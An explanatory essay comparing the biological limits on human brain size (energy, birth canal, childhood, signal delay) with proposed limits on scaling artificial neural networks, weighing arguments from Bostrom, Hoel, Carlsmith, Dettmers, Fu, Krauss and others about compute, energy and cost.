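# Do artificial neural networks face limits like those on brain size?

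## Brains, networks and what limits their size

The human brain is the largest of any primate's. Biologists have proposed several reasons why it did not grow larger, including the food a brain needs, the difficulty of birth, and the many years a child takes to grow up. An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. It does not have to fit inside a skull or be born, but it needs electricity, cooling, chips, fast links between the chips, and data to learn from. Researchers disagree about whether these needs limit the size of networks in the way that biology limits brains. The answer affects how large and capable artificial systems could become.

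### The human brain

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other neurons and, when the signals are strong enough, sends an electrical pulse down a thin fibre called the axon. The branches of the axon meet other cells at contact points called synapses. An adult human brain is usually said to have about 86 billion neurons and some 10^14 synapses, and to use about 20 watts of power. Balasubramanian (2021) notes in *Brain power* that the computer he was typing on needed 80 watts. The brain makes up 2 percent of the body's weight and uses about 20 percent of its energy.

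These figures are less certain than their popularity suggests. The 86 billion comes from a 2009 study of four male brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, reconstructed the four counts, which range from about 79 to 95 billion, and calculated that so small a sample only places the average between 73 and 99 billion. A second group applied the same method to the brains of five elderly women, and its data give an average between 61 and 73 billion. Nobody has explained the difference. Synapse counts are even less certain. *Your brain runs on a light bulb*, a popular essay, gives a quadrillion (10^15), ten times the figure above. An error of a third in the neuron count hardly affects a comparison with machines, but a tenfold error in the synapse count matters when comparing synapses with a network's parameters.

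A heavier brain does not always hold more neurons. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel compares species whose neurons her laboratory counted by breaking brain tissue down into a suspension of cell nuclei. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times heavier, but a primate brain with ten times as many is only 10 or 11 times heavier. A rodent brain as heavy as a human one would hold about 12 billion neurons. She argues that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain with an extremely large number of neurons, and that this number, more than the brain's weight, determines its abilities and how much energy it uses.

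### Proposed limits on brain size

Most accounts of what limits brain size start with energy, because every added neuron needs energy every day and an animal has only so many hours in which to eat. The next limit is the birth canal, since a baby's head has to pass through a pelvis that also serves for walking upright. A large brain also takes years to grow and learn skills, so the animal starts to reproduce late and depends on others for a long time. Almost all the energy that a brain uses turns into heat, which the body must carry away. Signals also take time to travel along axons, which are longer in a bigger brain.

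The science writer Douglas Fox surveys most of these limits in Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. An earlier version of the article, *The Limits of Intelligence*, also discusses heat as a limit. Each of these limits has its critics.

Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, argued that an ape on raw food cannot eat enough in a day to support both a very large body and a very large number of neurons. They proposed that *Homo erectus* probably escaped this limit by cooking. Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016), in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, kept the same energy use per neuron but dropped the assumption that calories gathered per hour depend on body size, which was based on ten living primates with largely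 plant diets. In their model, a 110-kilogram gorilla with 33 billion neurons needs 3,695 kilocalories a day. On the same food, a 100-kilogram gorilla could support about 60 billion neurons. They also found that hominin brain volume rose steadily, with no link to evidence of fire. The earliest clear trace of human fire in their list is about 790,000 years old, and brains had been expanding long before that. In their view, the important factor was how much food an hour of foraging brought in. Energy remains a limit in both models, but the two teams disagree about what set it and how our ancestors loosened it.

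An older energy argument, from Aiello and Wheeler, has held up less well. They proposed that the human brain could grow because the gut, which also uses a lot of energy, shrank. Cornélio and colleagues report that Navarrete and colleagues looked for this trade-off across 100 species of mammals and did not find it.

Researchers also disagree about why humans are born so early in their brain development. Human newborns have brains only 28 percent the size of their mothers', against an average of 43 percent in other primates. The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn attributed this early birth to an "obstetrical dilemma": walking upright favours a compact pelvis, but a big-headed baby needs a roomy one. Critics point to small studies that found no clear link between hip width and the energy needed to walk. Grunstra, Betti and colleagues (2023), in *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, reply that reanalysis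 of such data shows a weak link, and that a wider birth canal also raises the risk of pelvic floor disorders. Others think the mother's metabolism determines when birth happens, because she cannot feed a larger fetus for longer. *Take it to the limit* (2023) treats the choice between these explanations as unsettled.

Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, measured primates' pelvic openings in three dimensions and compared them with the heads of newborns. Humans have the tightest fit among living apes, but galagos, squirrel monkeys and patas monkeys have a tighter one. In squirrel monkeys the head can be larger than the opening, though a face-first delivery may ease its passage. A tight fit is therefore not a sign of an unusually big brain. Nor does it show by itself that birth kept the human brain from evolving to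 be larger, especially since much of human brain growth happens after birth.

A childhood of almost 20 years, the figure in *Development of foraging skills in two orangutan populations*, seems a heavy burden. According to *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* (2026), Isler and van Schaik proposed a "gray ceiling" for apes, a brain weight of about 700 grams above which the young would need more calories than a mother alone could supply. Human brains weigh twice that, and the proposed explanation is cooperative breeding, in which others help the mother raise her young. *Slowly but Surely* (Song and van Schaik, 2025) used long-term records of 18 wild primate species and found that the young of larger-brained species survive better, even in their first year, which offsets some of the burden.

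Delay is the most physical of the five limits, and animals can reduce it but not eliminate it. Signals between the two halves of the human brain take 3 to 300 milliseconds, according to *The brain timewise*, but the fastest connections take under 5 milliseconds in all mammals, regardless of brain size, because a small share of axons is thicker in larger brains. Thickening all of them would make the brain impossibly large. Shrinking neurons to pack them closer together also has a limit. The Cambridge neuroscientist Simon Laughlin told Scientific American that axons thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres become "impossibly noisy" because they have so few ion channels, the protein gates that produce the pulse, that one opening by accident can set off a false signal.

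Nobody has shown which of these limits stopped the growth of the human brain, or whether one alone did. It is also unsettled whether social life, diet or length of life best explains primate brain size. *Whatever you want* (2019), which covers these rival explanations, has the subtitle "Inconsistent results are the rule, not the exception".

### Artificial neural networks

Each "neuron" in an artificial network multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. Engineers arrange many such units in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. A layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 inputs each has a million weights. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and a "large" network is one with many parameters. People who compare networks with brains usually liken a parameter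 to a synapse, since both determine how strongly one unit affects another. The likeness is loose, because a synapse is living tissue with its own chemistry rather than a single stored number.

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, read and write text in tokens. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so a 90,000-word novel is about 120,000 tokens.

Training sets the parameters. The program predicts the next token in a text, compares its prediction with the actual token, works out which way a small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Inference is the use of the trained network to compute one output token after another, with the parameters fixed. A brain has no such division, because people go on learning while they work. The owner of a network pays a large sum for training before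 the network is of any use, then pays for inference every time someone uses it.

The computation needed to train or run a network is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of these operations per second. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a network of 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion FLOP to process a token. Training needs about three times as much per token, because the program also has to trace the error back through the layers. Some designs run only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The amount of arithmetic then depends on the active parameters, while the memory required depends on the total.

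This arithmetic runs on accelerators, chips such as GPUs and TPUs that do many multiplications at once. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator released in 2022, draws about 700 watts, or 35 times the power of a brain. At two bytes per parameter, a network of 100 billion parameters fills 200 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on a standard H100. Engineers therefore spread large networks over many chips, which exchange numbers over links called the interconnect. The network's speed then depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second, and latency, the delay before even the shortest message arrives, as well as on the speed of the arithmetic.

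There is no agreed way to convert the brain's activity into FLOP/s, so the limits of brains and artificial networks are easier to compare than their computing output. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* cites a figure of at least 10^17 operations per second for the brain's synapses, but adds that the analogy with digital computers "should not be taken literally". A researcher for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods of estimation, including one based on the brain's mechanisms and one based on its energy budget.

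### Binding constraints, ceilings and prices

When several limits apply at once, the one that stops growth first is the binding constraint. In an invented example, a laboratory has enough electricity for a network of 800 billion parameters, enough memory for 500 billion and enough training data for 600 billion. Memory is the binding constraint, so the largest network it can build has 500 billion parameters. Doubling the electricity supply would not allow a larger one. Doubling the memory would provide room for 1,000 billion parameters, but the training data would limit the network to 600 billion, one fifth more than before. If the laboratory also doubled its data, it could reach 800 billion parameters, and electricity would become the binding constraint.

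Likewise, if food limited our ancestors' brain size, a wider pelvis would not have given them bigger brains. We can therefore conclude little from the fact that computers have no birth canal unless we know whether the birth canal limited brain size and what limits the size of networks now.

Real limits also affect each other more than the three in the example do. Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but speeds up its pulses by only about 40 percent, according to the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian in Scientific American, so widening axons to relax the limit on delay tightens the limit on energy.

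Limits also differ in kind. Some are hard limits, which nothing can pass. No amount of energy, for example, will make a signal travel faster than light. Others are trade-offs, which stop growth only where the drawbacks of growing further outweigh the benefits. The gorilla faces a trade-off, because it could feed 27 billion more neurons if it were 10 kilograms lighter. The "gray ceiling" on ape brains is also a trade-off, despite its name, if helpers can share the feeding of the young. Laughlin doubts that brain function has any hard limit comparable to the speed of light, and expects "a law of diminishing returns". If he is right, the limits on brains are mostly trade-offs, and where growth stops depends as much on how a larger brain benefits the animal as on what the animal must give up for it.

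A shortage of resources can stop growth as completely as a fixed limit can. This happens when an animal cannot find the extra food a larger brain needs, or when a company cannot pay for a larger power station. But growth can start again if the requirements fall or more resources become available.

### The proposed correspondences

Comparisons between brains and machines usually match a specific limit on one with a specific limit on the other. Fox, in Scientific American, likens ion channels to transistors, the switches on a chip, because both become unreliable when they are very small and reducing noise in either takes more energy. *Brain Efficiency*, an essay by Jacob Cannell, compares the energy needed to send signals through the brain's wiring with the energy GPUs use. Other pairings are looser, such as the one between the birth canal and the largest chip a factory can make. The table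 lists seven pairings, all of them proposals. Each could be wrong, either because the biological limit never held brains back or because its counterpart in machines works by a different mechanism.

| Limit on brains | Proposed counterpart in machines | Supposed likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Upkeep of living tissue | Cost of inference | A cost that recurs for as long as the system is in use |
| Food | Electricity | The supply of energy |
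| Body heat | Chip heat | Waste that the system must shed before it does damage |
| Birth canal | Chip size | A bound on the largest single piece |
| Axon delay | Interconnect latency | Distant parts wait longer for each other's signals |
| Childhood | Training time | A long wait before the system is useful |
| Experience | Training data | The material from which the system learns |

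## The view that machines escape the limits on brains

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel stated this view in May 2023 in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. A brain, he wrote, has to fit inside a skull that can pass through a birth canal, a few thousand genes have to carry the instructions for building it, and the body has to feed it. He argued that artificial networks have none of these constraints, so engineers can keep adding units and data, limited only by the supply of computing power. In his words, "organic brains are limited, digital brains aren't". The prospect alarmed him, and he called for a cap on the size of training runs.

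The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith makes a more guarded claim in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy. He lists the constraints on the human brain: the number of cells, energy, communication speed, the rate at which neurons fire, memory, the reliability of the parts, and how fast information gets in and out. He argues that "some or all" of these do not apply to other possible minds, and that such minds could very likely learn and reason much better than people can. The phrase "some or all" allows for a machine that has no skull to limit its size but is still short of energy.

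The view rests on an argument with four premises, although neither author sets it out in this form:

1. Biological limits stopped human brains from growing larger.
2. Machines do not have those limits.
3. No other limit will stop the growth of machines soon.
4. A larger system is a more capable one.

If all four are true, machines can become far more capable than human brains, and fairly soon.

Hoel assumes without argument that biological limits stopped the human brain from growing. Carlsmith says only that the limits exist. If brains stopped growing for another reason, such as a lack of benefit from further size, not having to fit inside a skull would help a machine much less than Hoel supposes.

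### Bostrom's hardware advantages

The fullest defence of the claim that machines lack the brain's limits is in *Superintelligence* (2014), where the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists ten advantages that machines have over brains, five in hardware and five in software. Carlsmith takes his hardware figures from the book.

Bostrom starts with the speed of the basic elements. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. The brain makes up for its slow neurons by using a great many at once, but anything it does in under a second can still involve no more than about a hundred steps in sequence. Some computations cannot be done in parallel because each step needs the result of the one before, so a fast processor would help with them where extra neurons would not.

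The next advantage he lists is the speed of internal communication. Axons carry signals at 120 metres per second or less. Light, which can carry signals between processors, travels at 300 million metres per second, 2.5 million times faster.

The number of elements comes third. Bostrom thinks skull volume and energy supply are the most obvious limits on how many neurons a brain can have. He adds that cooling, development time and signal delay may also limit larger brains. Biologists give a similar list, but theirs includes the birth canal. Bostrom describes computer hardware, by contrast, as "indefinitely scalable up to very high physical limits". A supercomputer can fill a warehouse and use cables to draw on more machines elsewhere.

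The other two hardware advantages are storage and durability. People can hold only four or five items in working memory, and Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult's long-term memory stores about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. Transistors are more reliable than neurons, and they do not tire after a few hours or decay after a few decades.

The software advantages exist because a program is a file. Its owner can edit it, copy it, and pass what one copy has learned to all the others. Bostrom imagines a billion copies that update each other every hour. An owner who cannot build a larger network may still be able to get around that limit by running more copies of the existing one.

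### The ten-millisecond example

Bostrom illustrates how signal speed affects size by asking how large a system could be if a signal had to travel between any two of its parts and back within 10 milliseconds. A signal moving at 120 metres per second covers 0.6 metres in the 5 milliseconds available each way, so the largest brain that could meet this requirement is a sphere 0.6 metres across, with a volume of about 0.11 cubic metres.

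He gives an electronic system a volume of 6.1 × 10^17 cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet. A sphere of that volume is about 1,050 kilometres across. A signal has to travel at 210,000 kilometres per second to cross it in 5 milliseconds, which is about 70% of the speed of light in a vacuum and close to the speed of light in optical fibre. The electronic system's volume is about 5 × 10^18 times that of the biological one.

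The biological half of the example does not explain why human brains are the size they are. A human brain has a volume of about 0.0013 cubic metres. If its signals travelled at 120 metres per second, it could grow more than 80-fold before a round trip took 10 milliseconds. But only the fastest axons reach that speed. Most are far slower, so delay may affect real brains well before they reach Bostrom's limit.

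The electronic half has a different weakness, which is that ten milliseconds is a long time for a processor. A neuron can fire only twice in that time, but a 2-gigahertz processor goes through 20 million cycles. If a round trip had to take no more than two processor cycles, or one nanosecond, the electronic system could be only about 10 centimetres across, which is smaller than the sphere Bostrom allows the brain. A machine can therefore be enormously larger than a brain and coordinate its parts as quickly, or it can be enormously faster, but it cannot have the full advantage in both size and speed.

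Bostrom acknowledges this tension earlier in the same chapter. Light is about a million times faster than a jet plane, so to a mind that ran a million times faster than ours, a message to the other side of the world would seem to take as long as a flight there takes us. He expects very fast minds that work together to move into computers in the same building. Anders Sandberg, who has studied the physics of planet-sized computers, also finds that faster systems have to be smaller, and adds that concentrated systems have more trouble getting rid of heat.

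The example also leaves out how many exchanges a computation needs. Suppose a task requires 1,000 round trips, each of which must wait for the last. The machine the size of a dwarf planet would spend 10 seconds on them, while a machine 10.5 metres across with the same signal speed would spend a tenth of a millisecond. Spreading out a system therefore slows it more when its parts have to exchange signals more often.

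The example also leaves out bandwidth, since it deals only with latency. A link that carries 50 gigabytes a second takes four seconds to move the 200 gigabytes of a 100-billion-parameter network, 400 times the delay that Bostrom allows. Shortening the link would hardly help. The example therefore gives the largest size at which signals can arrive on time, but much more is needed to show that a machine of that size could work as one mind.

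### Parallel work and copying

Machines of any size gain from extra processors only if they can divide the work among them. Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), a survey he wrote as an associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes this problem seriously. It uses a formula known as Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of a program can run in parallel, then n processors make the program faster by a factor of

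1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

If 95 percent of a program can run in parallel, 1,000 processors make it almost 20 times faster. Even a million processors cannot make it more than 20 times faster, because the remaining 5 percent must run in sequence. Sotala warns that a computer with several orders of magnitude more power may therefore think only modestly faster.

Sotala has two replies. The first draws on the computer scientist John Gustafson, who observed that the parallel part of a problem tends to grow as people add data, while the sequential part stays the same. Extra processors therefore allow a larger problem to be solved in the same time, even if they may not finish the old one sooner. Sotala himself also suggests that parallel power could work like a larger working memory, letting a mind follow more trains of thought and weigh more facts in each decision. This is plausible for a system whose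 algorithms resemble the brain's, since the brain already does most of its work in parallel. But the benefit is weaker than one might expect from the ten-million-fold difference in element speed.

Copying avoids some of these difficulties, because separate copies can work on separate problems. Sotala writes that a human needs nine months in the womb and then two or three decades before doing productive work, whereas a digital mind is ready as soon as someone copies it onto suitable hardware. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), systems that run fast and in parallel could spend the equivalent of a million years studying a branch of mathematics that people discovered five years ago.

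But copies need hardware, and Sotala says the amount available limits the number of digital minds, just as food and medicine limit the number of humans. He also repeats the economist Robin Hanson's argument that owners would keep making copies until the wage a copy could earn fell to the cost of maintaining its hardware.

### Whether another limit comes first

The claim that no other limit will stop machines soon has the weakest support of the four. Its defenders mostly argue from physics. Sotala cites the physicist Seth Lloyd, who estimated that a one-litre, one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter could perform at most 10^40 operations a second. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) gives an upper estimate of 10^17 for the human brain. Lloyd's limit is 10^23 times higher, so even a very large error in the brain estimate would not bring it near that limit.

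This is good evidence against a hard limit just above the human brain, but poor evidence about the next ten years, because a shortage of chips or money could limit neural networks long before the laws of physics do.

In his early paper, Bostrom granted that computing power could not grow exponentially for ever. Even a civilisation that spread through space at the speed of light would gain territory only in proportion to the cube of time, and exponential growth eventually overtakes cubic growth. He expected the silicon technology of the day to reach its physical limit in about 2007 and other methods to replace it. He thought engineers could achieve brain-like computation simply by connecting many moderately fast processors, which is how companies now build their largest AI systems. He also wrote that funding for chip research would level off sooner or later, and that studies of what is physically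 feasible only show what will happen "given that people want it to happen".

Hoel says growth might stall because there isn't enough data or because training becomes too expensive, and he notes that the AI company Anthropic expected its next competitor to OpenAI's GPT-4 to cost a billion dollars to train. He regards any such stall as temporary because people who predicted limits to neural networks have been wrong before, as when the computer scientist Judea Pearl argued that systems based on fitting curves could never understand causes. But Pearl's argument was about what a network can learn, and failed predictions of that kind are weak evidence about the price of chips. Hoel also makes a large exception for the supply of computing power. If networks can grow only as far as that supply allows, then everything that restricts it, including electricity, chips and money, restricts the networks.

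Carlsmith's argument depends less on this premise. The passage on the brain's constraints is about which minds are eventually possible, so a delay of some decades would not refute it.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind take this view in the more recent *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They list six advantages of digital minds, including faster thinking, larger working memory and exact copying, and argue that all six increase as computers improve. They estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, investment in hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these multiply "effective compute" by a little over 11 each year, which they round down to ten. If that continued to the end of the decade, effective compute would be a thousand times today's.

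Effective compute, however, counts savings from better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Hardware alone grows 3.75-fold a year on these figures, or about 53-fold in three years, and most of that growth comes from increased spending. The forecast therefore depends heavily on investors' willingness to keep paying more each year.

The argument that machines escape the limits on brains assumes that they face no other limits, which Genewein and colleagues treat as an open research question. They think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts large groups of systems working together. But they say that diminishing returns or hard limits on computing might decide how far it gets, and that the current approach could equally well reach its natural limits by the end of the decade. They also say the brain may have one hardware advantage, since analog computation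 could in principle use less energy than digital computation.

### Size and capability

Hoel is the most committed to the claim that larger systems are more capable. He expects networks 10, 100 and then 1,000 times the size of a human brain to be smarter at each step. In 2023 he guessed that GPT-4 had about a trillion parameters, and that perhaps 20 to 50 trillion of a human brain's synapses serve abstract thought. By that estimate, a network only a few dozen times larger than GPT-4 would match us. Whales are an obvious difficulty for his view because their brains are larger than ours. He answers that much of a whale's brain serves its huge body, so intelligence depends on brain size relative to body size. Scientific American gives a similar explanation of why a cow is no smarter than a mouse, although its brain is more than 100 times larger.

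Sotala says that brain size seems to correlate with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species. He takes this to suggest that more parallel computing power could make a mind generally more intelligent.

Bostrom is less sure that size is what matters. He notes that human brains are only about three and a half times the size of chimpanzees', and that this difference, together with some changes in wiring, had enormous consequences. But he also thinks that elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than people, and he credits much of human achievement to particular features of the brain's architecture. If he is right, an engineer who enlarged a network without finding the right architecture might get a lot of computing power without exceptional intelligence.

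If extra size brought little, Carlsmith's conclusion could survive better than Hoel's, because Hoel's case depends almost entirely on size. A machine might still surpass people because it is faster, or because its owner can copy it or improve its design. Carlsmith also supports his argument with the differences in ability among humans and between species, and with machines that already outperform people at particular tasks.

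## The view that physics limits machines in the same way

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Tim Dettmers (2025) argues that human intelligence has already reached a limit set by energy, and that digital computers are close to "the same limits". He disputes the assumption that computing power can keep growing for a long time, which is usually made by people who think machines escape the limits on brains. Dettmers is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who works on running neural networks with less hardware. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do almost any intellectual task a person can.

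### The cost of moving data

In Dettmers's account, a useful computation gathers information from different places and then combines it into something new. Smaller transistors make the combining much more efficient. They help less with the gathering, because the data still has to travel across the chip, and Dettmers says the resources needed to move it rise with the square of the distance.

His example is the cache, a small store of memory close to a processor's arithmetic circuits. Chips usually have several levels of cache, all made with the same technology. The larger ones are slower because they take up more space, so most of their memory is further from the circuits. Memory now fills almost the whole area of a chip. Dettmers says a company could easily build a chip that performs 10^19 operations a second, but no memory could supply numbers fast enough for it to run at that speed.

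A rough calculation shows how large the shortfall would be. A chip that produces one token at a time performs two operations and reads two bytes per parameter, so it has to read about one byte per operation. At 10^19 operations a second, it would have to read 10 million terabytes a second. An H100's memory supplies about three terabytes a second. Engineers narrow the gap by processing many tokens each time the chip reads a parameter, but even with 1,000 tokens at once, the chip would need 10,000 terabytes a second.

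Dettmers thinks the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is already close to the best that physics allows. Some of its layers work on each token separately, while others, called attention layers, gather information from the rest of the text. He divides computation into the same two parts and considers these layers the simplest way to do each. This is an expert's judgment, since he doesn't calculate the physical optimum in the essay.

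In an earlier forum comment, written while he was a doctoral student, Dettmers argued that nobody could build silicon as dense in computing power as the brain because it would overheat. He also thought that stacking memory in layers was almost too unreliable to be worth the money. Stacked memory is now standard on AI accelerators, and the 2025 essay lists it among the features that improved GPUs.

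### Two brains in pregnancy

Dettmers says that food limits how many neurons any animal can have, and that a primate's average calorie intake predicts its number of neurons with 99 percent accuracy. Cooking raised this limit for humans. Pregnancy then set a second limit, because a mother has to feed two brains. If human brains were any bigger, he argues, her gut could not supply enough nutrients to keep both alive. He rejects the explanation that the birth canal limits human brain size.

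The biology is much less settled than he suggests. Cornélio and colleagues dispute that cooking made the difference, and in their model the number of neurons an animal can feed also depends on its body weight.

The pregnancy argument has some support, since a mother's metabolism may help to determine when birth happens. But a newborn's brain is 28 percent of the size of its mother's, and would need only about 5.6 watts if it used energy at the adult rate. If both brains were 10 percent larger, the mother would then need about 53 more kilocalories a day. A larger-brained fetus might burden her in other ways, and fetal tissue may not use energy at the adult rate, but it is hard to believe that such a small increase made slightly larger brains impossible. Most of the brain's growth also happens after birth.

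Even if Dettmers is right about pregnancy, the mechanism does not carry over to machines. In his argument, the mother cannot absorb enough energy, whereas digital computers run short of efficient ways to move data. In both cases, each further increase in size becomes harder to supply.

### The forecast

Dettmers bases his forecast on the claim that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. He argues that this happens because resources take up space, which makes it harder to bring more of them together in one place, and because new ideas in a mature field mostly refine old ones. He points to particle physics, where experiments that cost billions of dollars have mainly ruled out theories.

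Suppose each equal improvement in a network takes ten times as much computing as the last. If chips become ten times cheaper between improvements, each one costs the same. If chips stop getting cheaper and one network costs 100 million dollars to train, the next three cost 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion. Dettmers believes that AI has moved from the first situation to the second.

Dettmers says GPUs reached their best performance for the money in about 2018, and that manufacturers have since relied on features they can add only once. The clearest example is lower precision. A chip that stores numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 can do roughly twice as much arithmetic, and going to 4 bits doubles it again, but only two more halvings are possible before each number is a single bit. Dettmers thinks even those would bring trade-offs instead of clear gains. Better ways of connecting chips within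 a rack still help, but he expects the gains from them to run out in 2026 or 2027. He concludes that there are "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

The essay gives no price data for its claim about GPUs, and other researchers see a different trend. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows 1.5-fold a year, which would make it 17 times as much in 2025 as in 2018. The disagreement may be partly about what to count, since lower precision raises the number of operations per dollar and Dettmers treats this as a one-off gain. But a one-off gain still makes training cheaper. His argument better supports a warning that the gains will run out than a claim that they stopped in 2018.

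Dettmers calls further scaling "physically infeasible", although most of his argument is about cost. A company that could pay ten times more could take another step, so the limit is a trade-off, though a steep one. A network two steps beyond the 100-billion-dollar one would cost 10 trillion dollars, about a third of what the United States economy produces in a year.

### Fu's reply and the evidence from 2026

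Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, answered within days. He also works for Together AI, which rents out computing power and writes software to make chips run faster. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), a summary of his argument, leading training runs often use only about 20 percent of the arithmetic their chips can perform, and the share is often below 10 percent when companies run trained models for users. Fu also argues that existing models don't show what current hardware can do, because companies trained them on older chips. In December 2025, clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs had yet to affect those models.

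The utilisation figure is good evidence that the hardware has room for improvement, but the room is limited. Raising utilisation from 20 percent to 100 percent would multiply useful computing by five, and no software could reach 100 percent. If computing hardware keeps growing 3.75-fold a year, as the figures from Genewein and colleagues imply, a fivefold gain equals a little over one year of growth. The low figure also partly supports Dettmers, because slow data delivery is one reason chips sit idle.

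The two men debated the question in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?*. They agreed that AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, were already useful. Fu said agents could now help write the low-level code that runs on GPUs, which is among the hardest kinds of programming. Although Dettmers doubts that computing can keep growing, he told people to use agents or be left behind.

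Fu's point about the delay between chips and models looks right so far. In September 2026, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, said that OpenAI's new model Astra had trained on 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). His company sells these chips, so he isn't a neutral source. If he is right, hardware on the scale Fu described had produced a leading model within a year.

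A cluster of 100,000 chips shows that a company was willing to buy or rent them, and the rapid growth of data centers shows the same for the industry. We can't tell from either whether Dettmers was right about GPUs, because neither shows whether a dollar buys more computing than it did in 2018.

The progress of the models does not settle the question either. Dettmers suggested in 2025 that Google's then-latest Gemini model might be the start of a plateau, but models have clearly kept improving in 2026. However, models can improve without better chips if companies spend more, write better software or train on better data. His suggestion of a plateau therefore looks wrong, though his claim about hardware remains open. His forecast of one or two more years of scaling runs until at least December 2026.

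Huang also declared that Astra was AGI. That does not count against Dettmers, whose definition requires a machine to do physical work as well.

### Krauss's ten terawatts

The idea that energy rules out machines like us is older than Dettmers's essay. In *What, Me Worry?*, the physicist Lawrence Krauss (2015) wrote that a computer that matched the human mind's storage and processing power would need more than 10 terawatts, over half of all the power humanity used at the time. He put the brain's power use at about 10 watts, which made computers a trillion times less efficient. He said that computers' efficiency doubled every three years, so closing the gap would take 40 doublings, or 120 years. He thought this extremely unlikely without a fundamental change in how computers work.

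Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, inferred what Krauss must have assumed. An average computer of the time used about 25 nanojoules per operation. At that rate, 10 terawatts can power 4 × 10^20 operations a second, far more than most researchers thought the brain performed. The median of one collection of estimates was 10^18. By Sandberg's figures, a good GPU of the period needed only 0.04 nanojoules per operation. The table shows how much the assumed number of operations and the energy per operation matter.

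| Brain's operations per second | Energy per operation | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^20 | 25 nanojoules | 10 terawatts |
| 10^18 | 25 nanojoules | 25 gigawatts |
| 10^18 | 0.04 nanojoules | 40 megawatts |

The last figure is 250,000 times smaller than the first. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 1,000 of them would reach 10^18 while drawing about 700 kilowatts. None of these figures is reliable, because researchers don't agree on how many operations the brain performs. Sandberg remarks that this way of estimating energy "will give you any answer you want", and in earlier work he had used figures as high as 10^25 to be on the safe side.

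His other, more important reply is that a machine need not copy the firing of neurons to think as well as a brain. Krauss had assumed that it must do as much computing as one. A person using billions of neurons might take an hour to sort a list of 1,000 items, while a computer does it in microseconds. Even a model of a neuron can be much simpler than the real cell. One detailed model takes 1,200 operations to simulate a millisecond of activity, and a simpler one that reproduces much of the same behaviour takes 13.

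Sorting is a favorable example for Sandberg because computers have always been good at it, and savings that large may not be possible for general reasoning. He admits that we cannot know how much computation intelligence requires until we understand intelligence. That uncertainty weakens Krauss's argument more than Sandberg's, because Krauss's depends on the required amount being high.

### The energy needs of superintelligence

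Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, revived the objection with much larger numbers. They calculate the power that an artificial superintelligence would need as

E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s.

E_brain is the power of a human brain, which they put at 12 watts. The factor f is how much more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same work, G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to match, and s is the factor by which it must surpass them. They set f at 2.7 × 10^13 and G at 8 billion. They set s at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The result is 7.8 × 10^24 watts. A machine that had to surpass only one person would still need 9.7 × 10^14 watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States in 2022.

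Stiefel and Coggan's result depends almost entirely on f, which they derive from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in fine biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts, and the computer ran for more than eight hours to cover one second of brain activity. Stiefel and Coggan scale this power up to a human brain, which gives 2.7 gigawatts, and compare it with the brain's own 12 watts. They then multiply by 30,000 because the simulation ran that many times slower than a living brain. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10^8, but they mistakenly use 9 × 10^8, so f is four times too high on their own figures.

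Estimates of the power needed to simulate a brain can differ greatly depending on how much detail the simulation includes. *AHaH Computing* (2014) scaled up an IBM simulation that used simpler neurons and found that a human-sized cortex would need just over 7 gigawatts to run in real time. Stiefel and Coggan's figures imply about 3 × 10^14 watts for a whole brain in real time, about 46,000 times as much. The cortex is only part of the brain, but that explains little of the difference.

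Stiefel and Coggan, writing seven years after Sandberg's reply, respond to its central point. They agree that a machine need not copy the brain's exact structure, but argue that it must still do the same amount of computation. They compare the machine to a car, which differs from an ox but needs the same energy to pull a cart a given distance.

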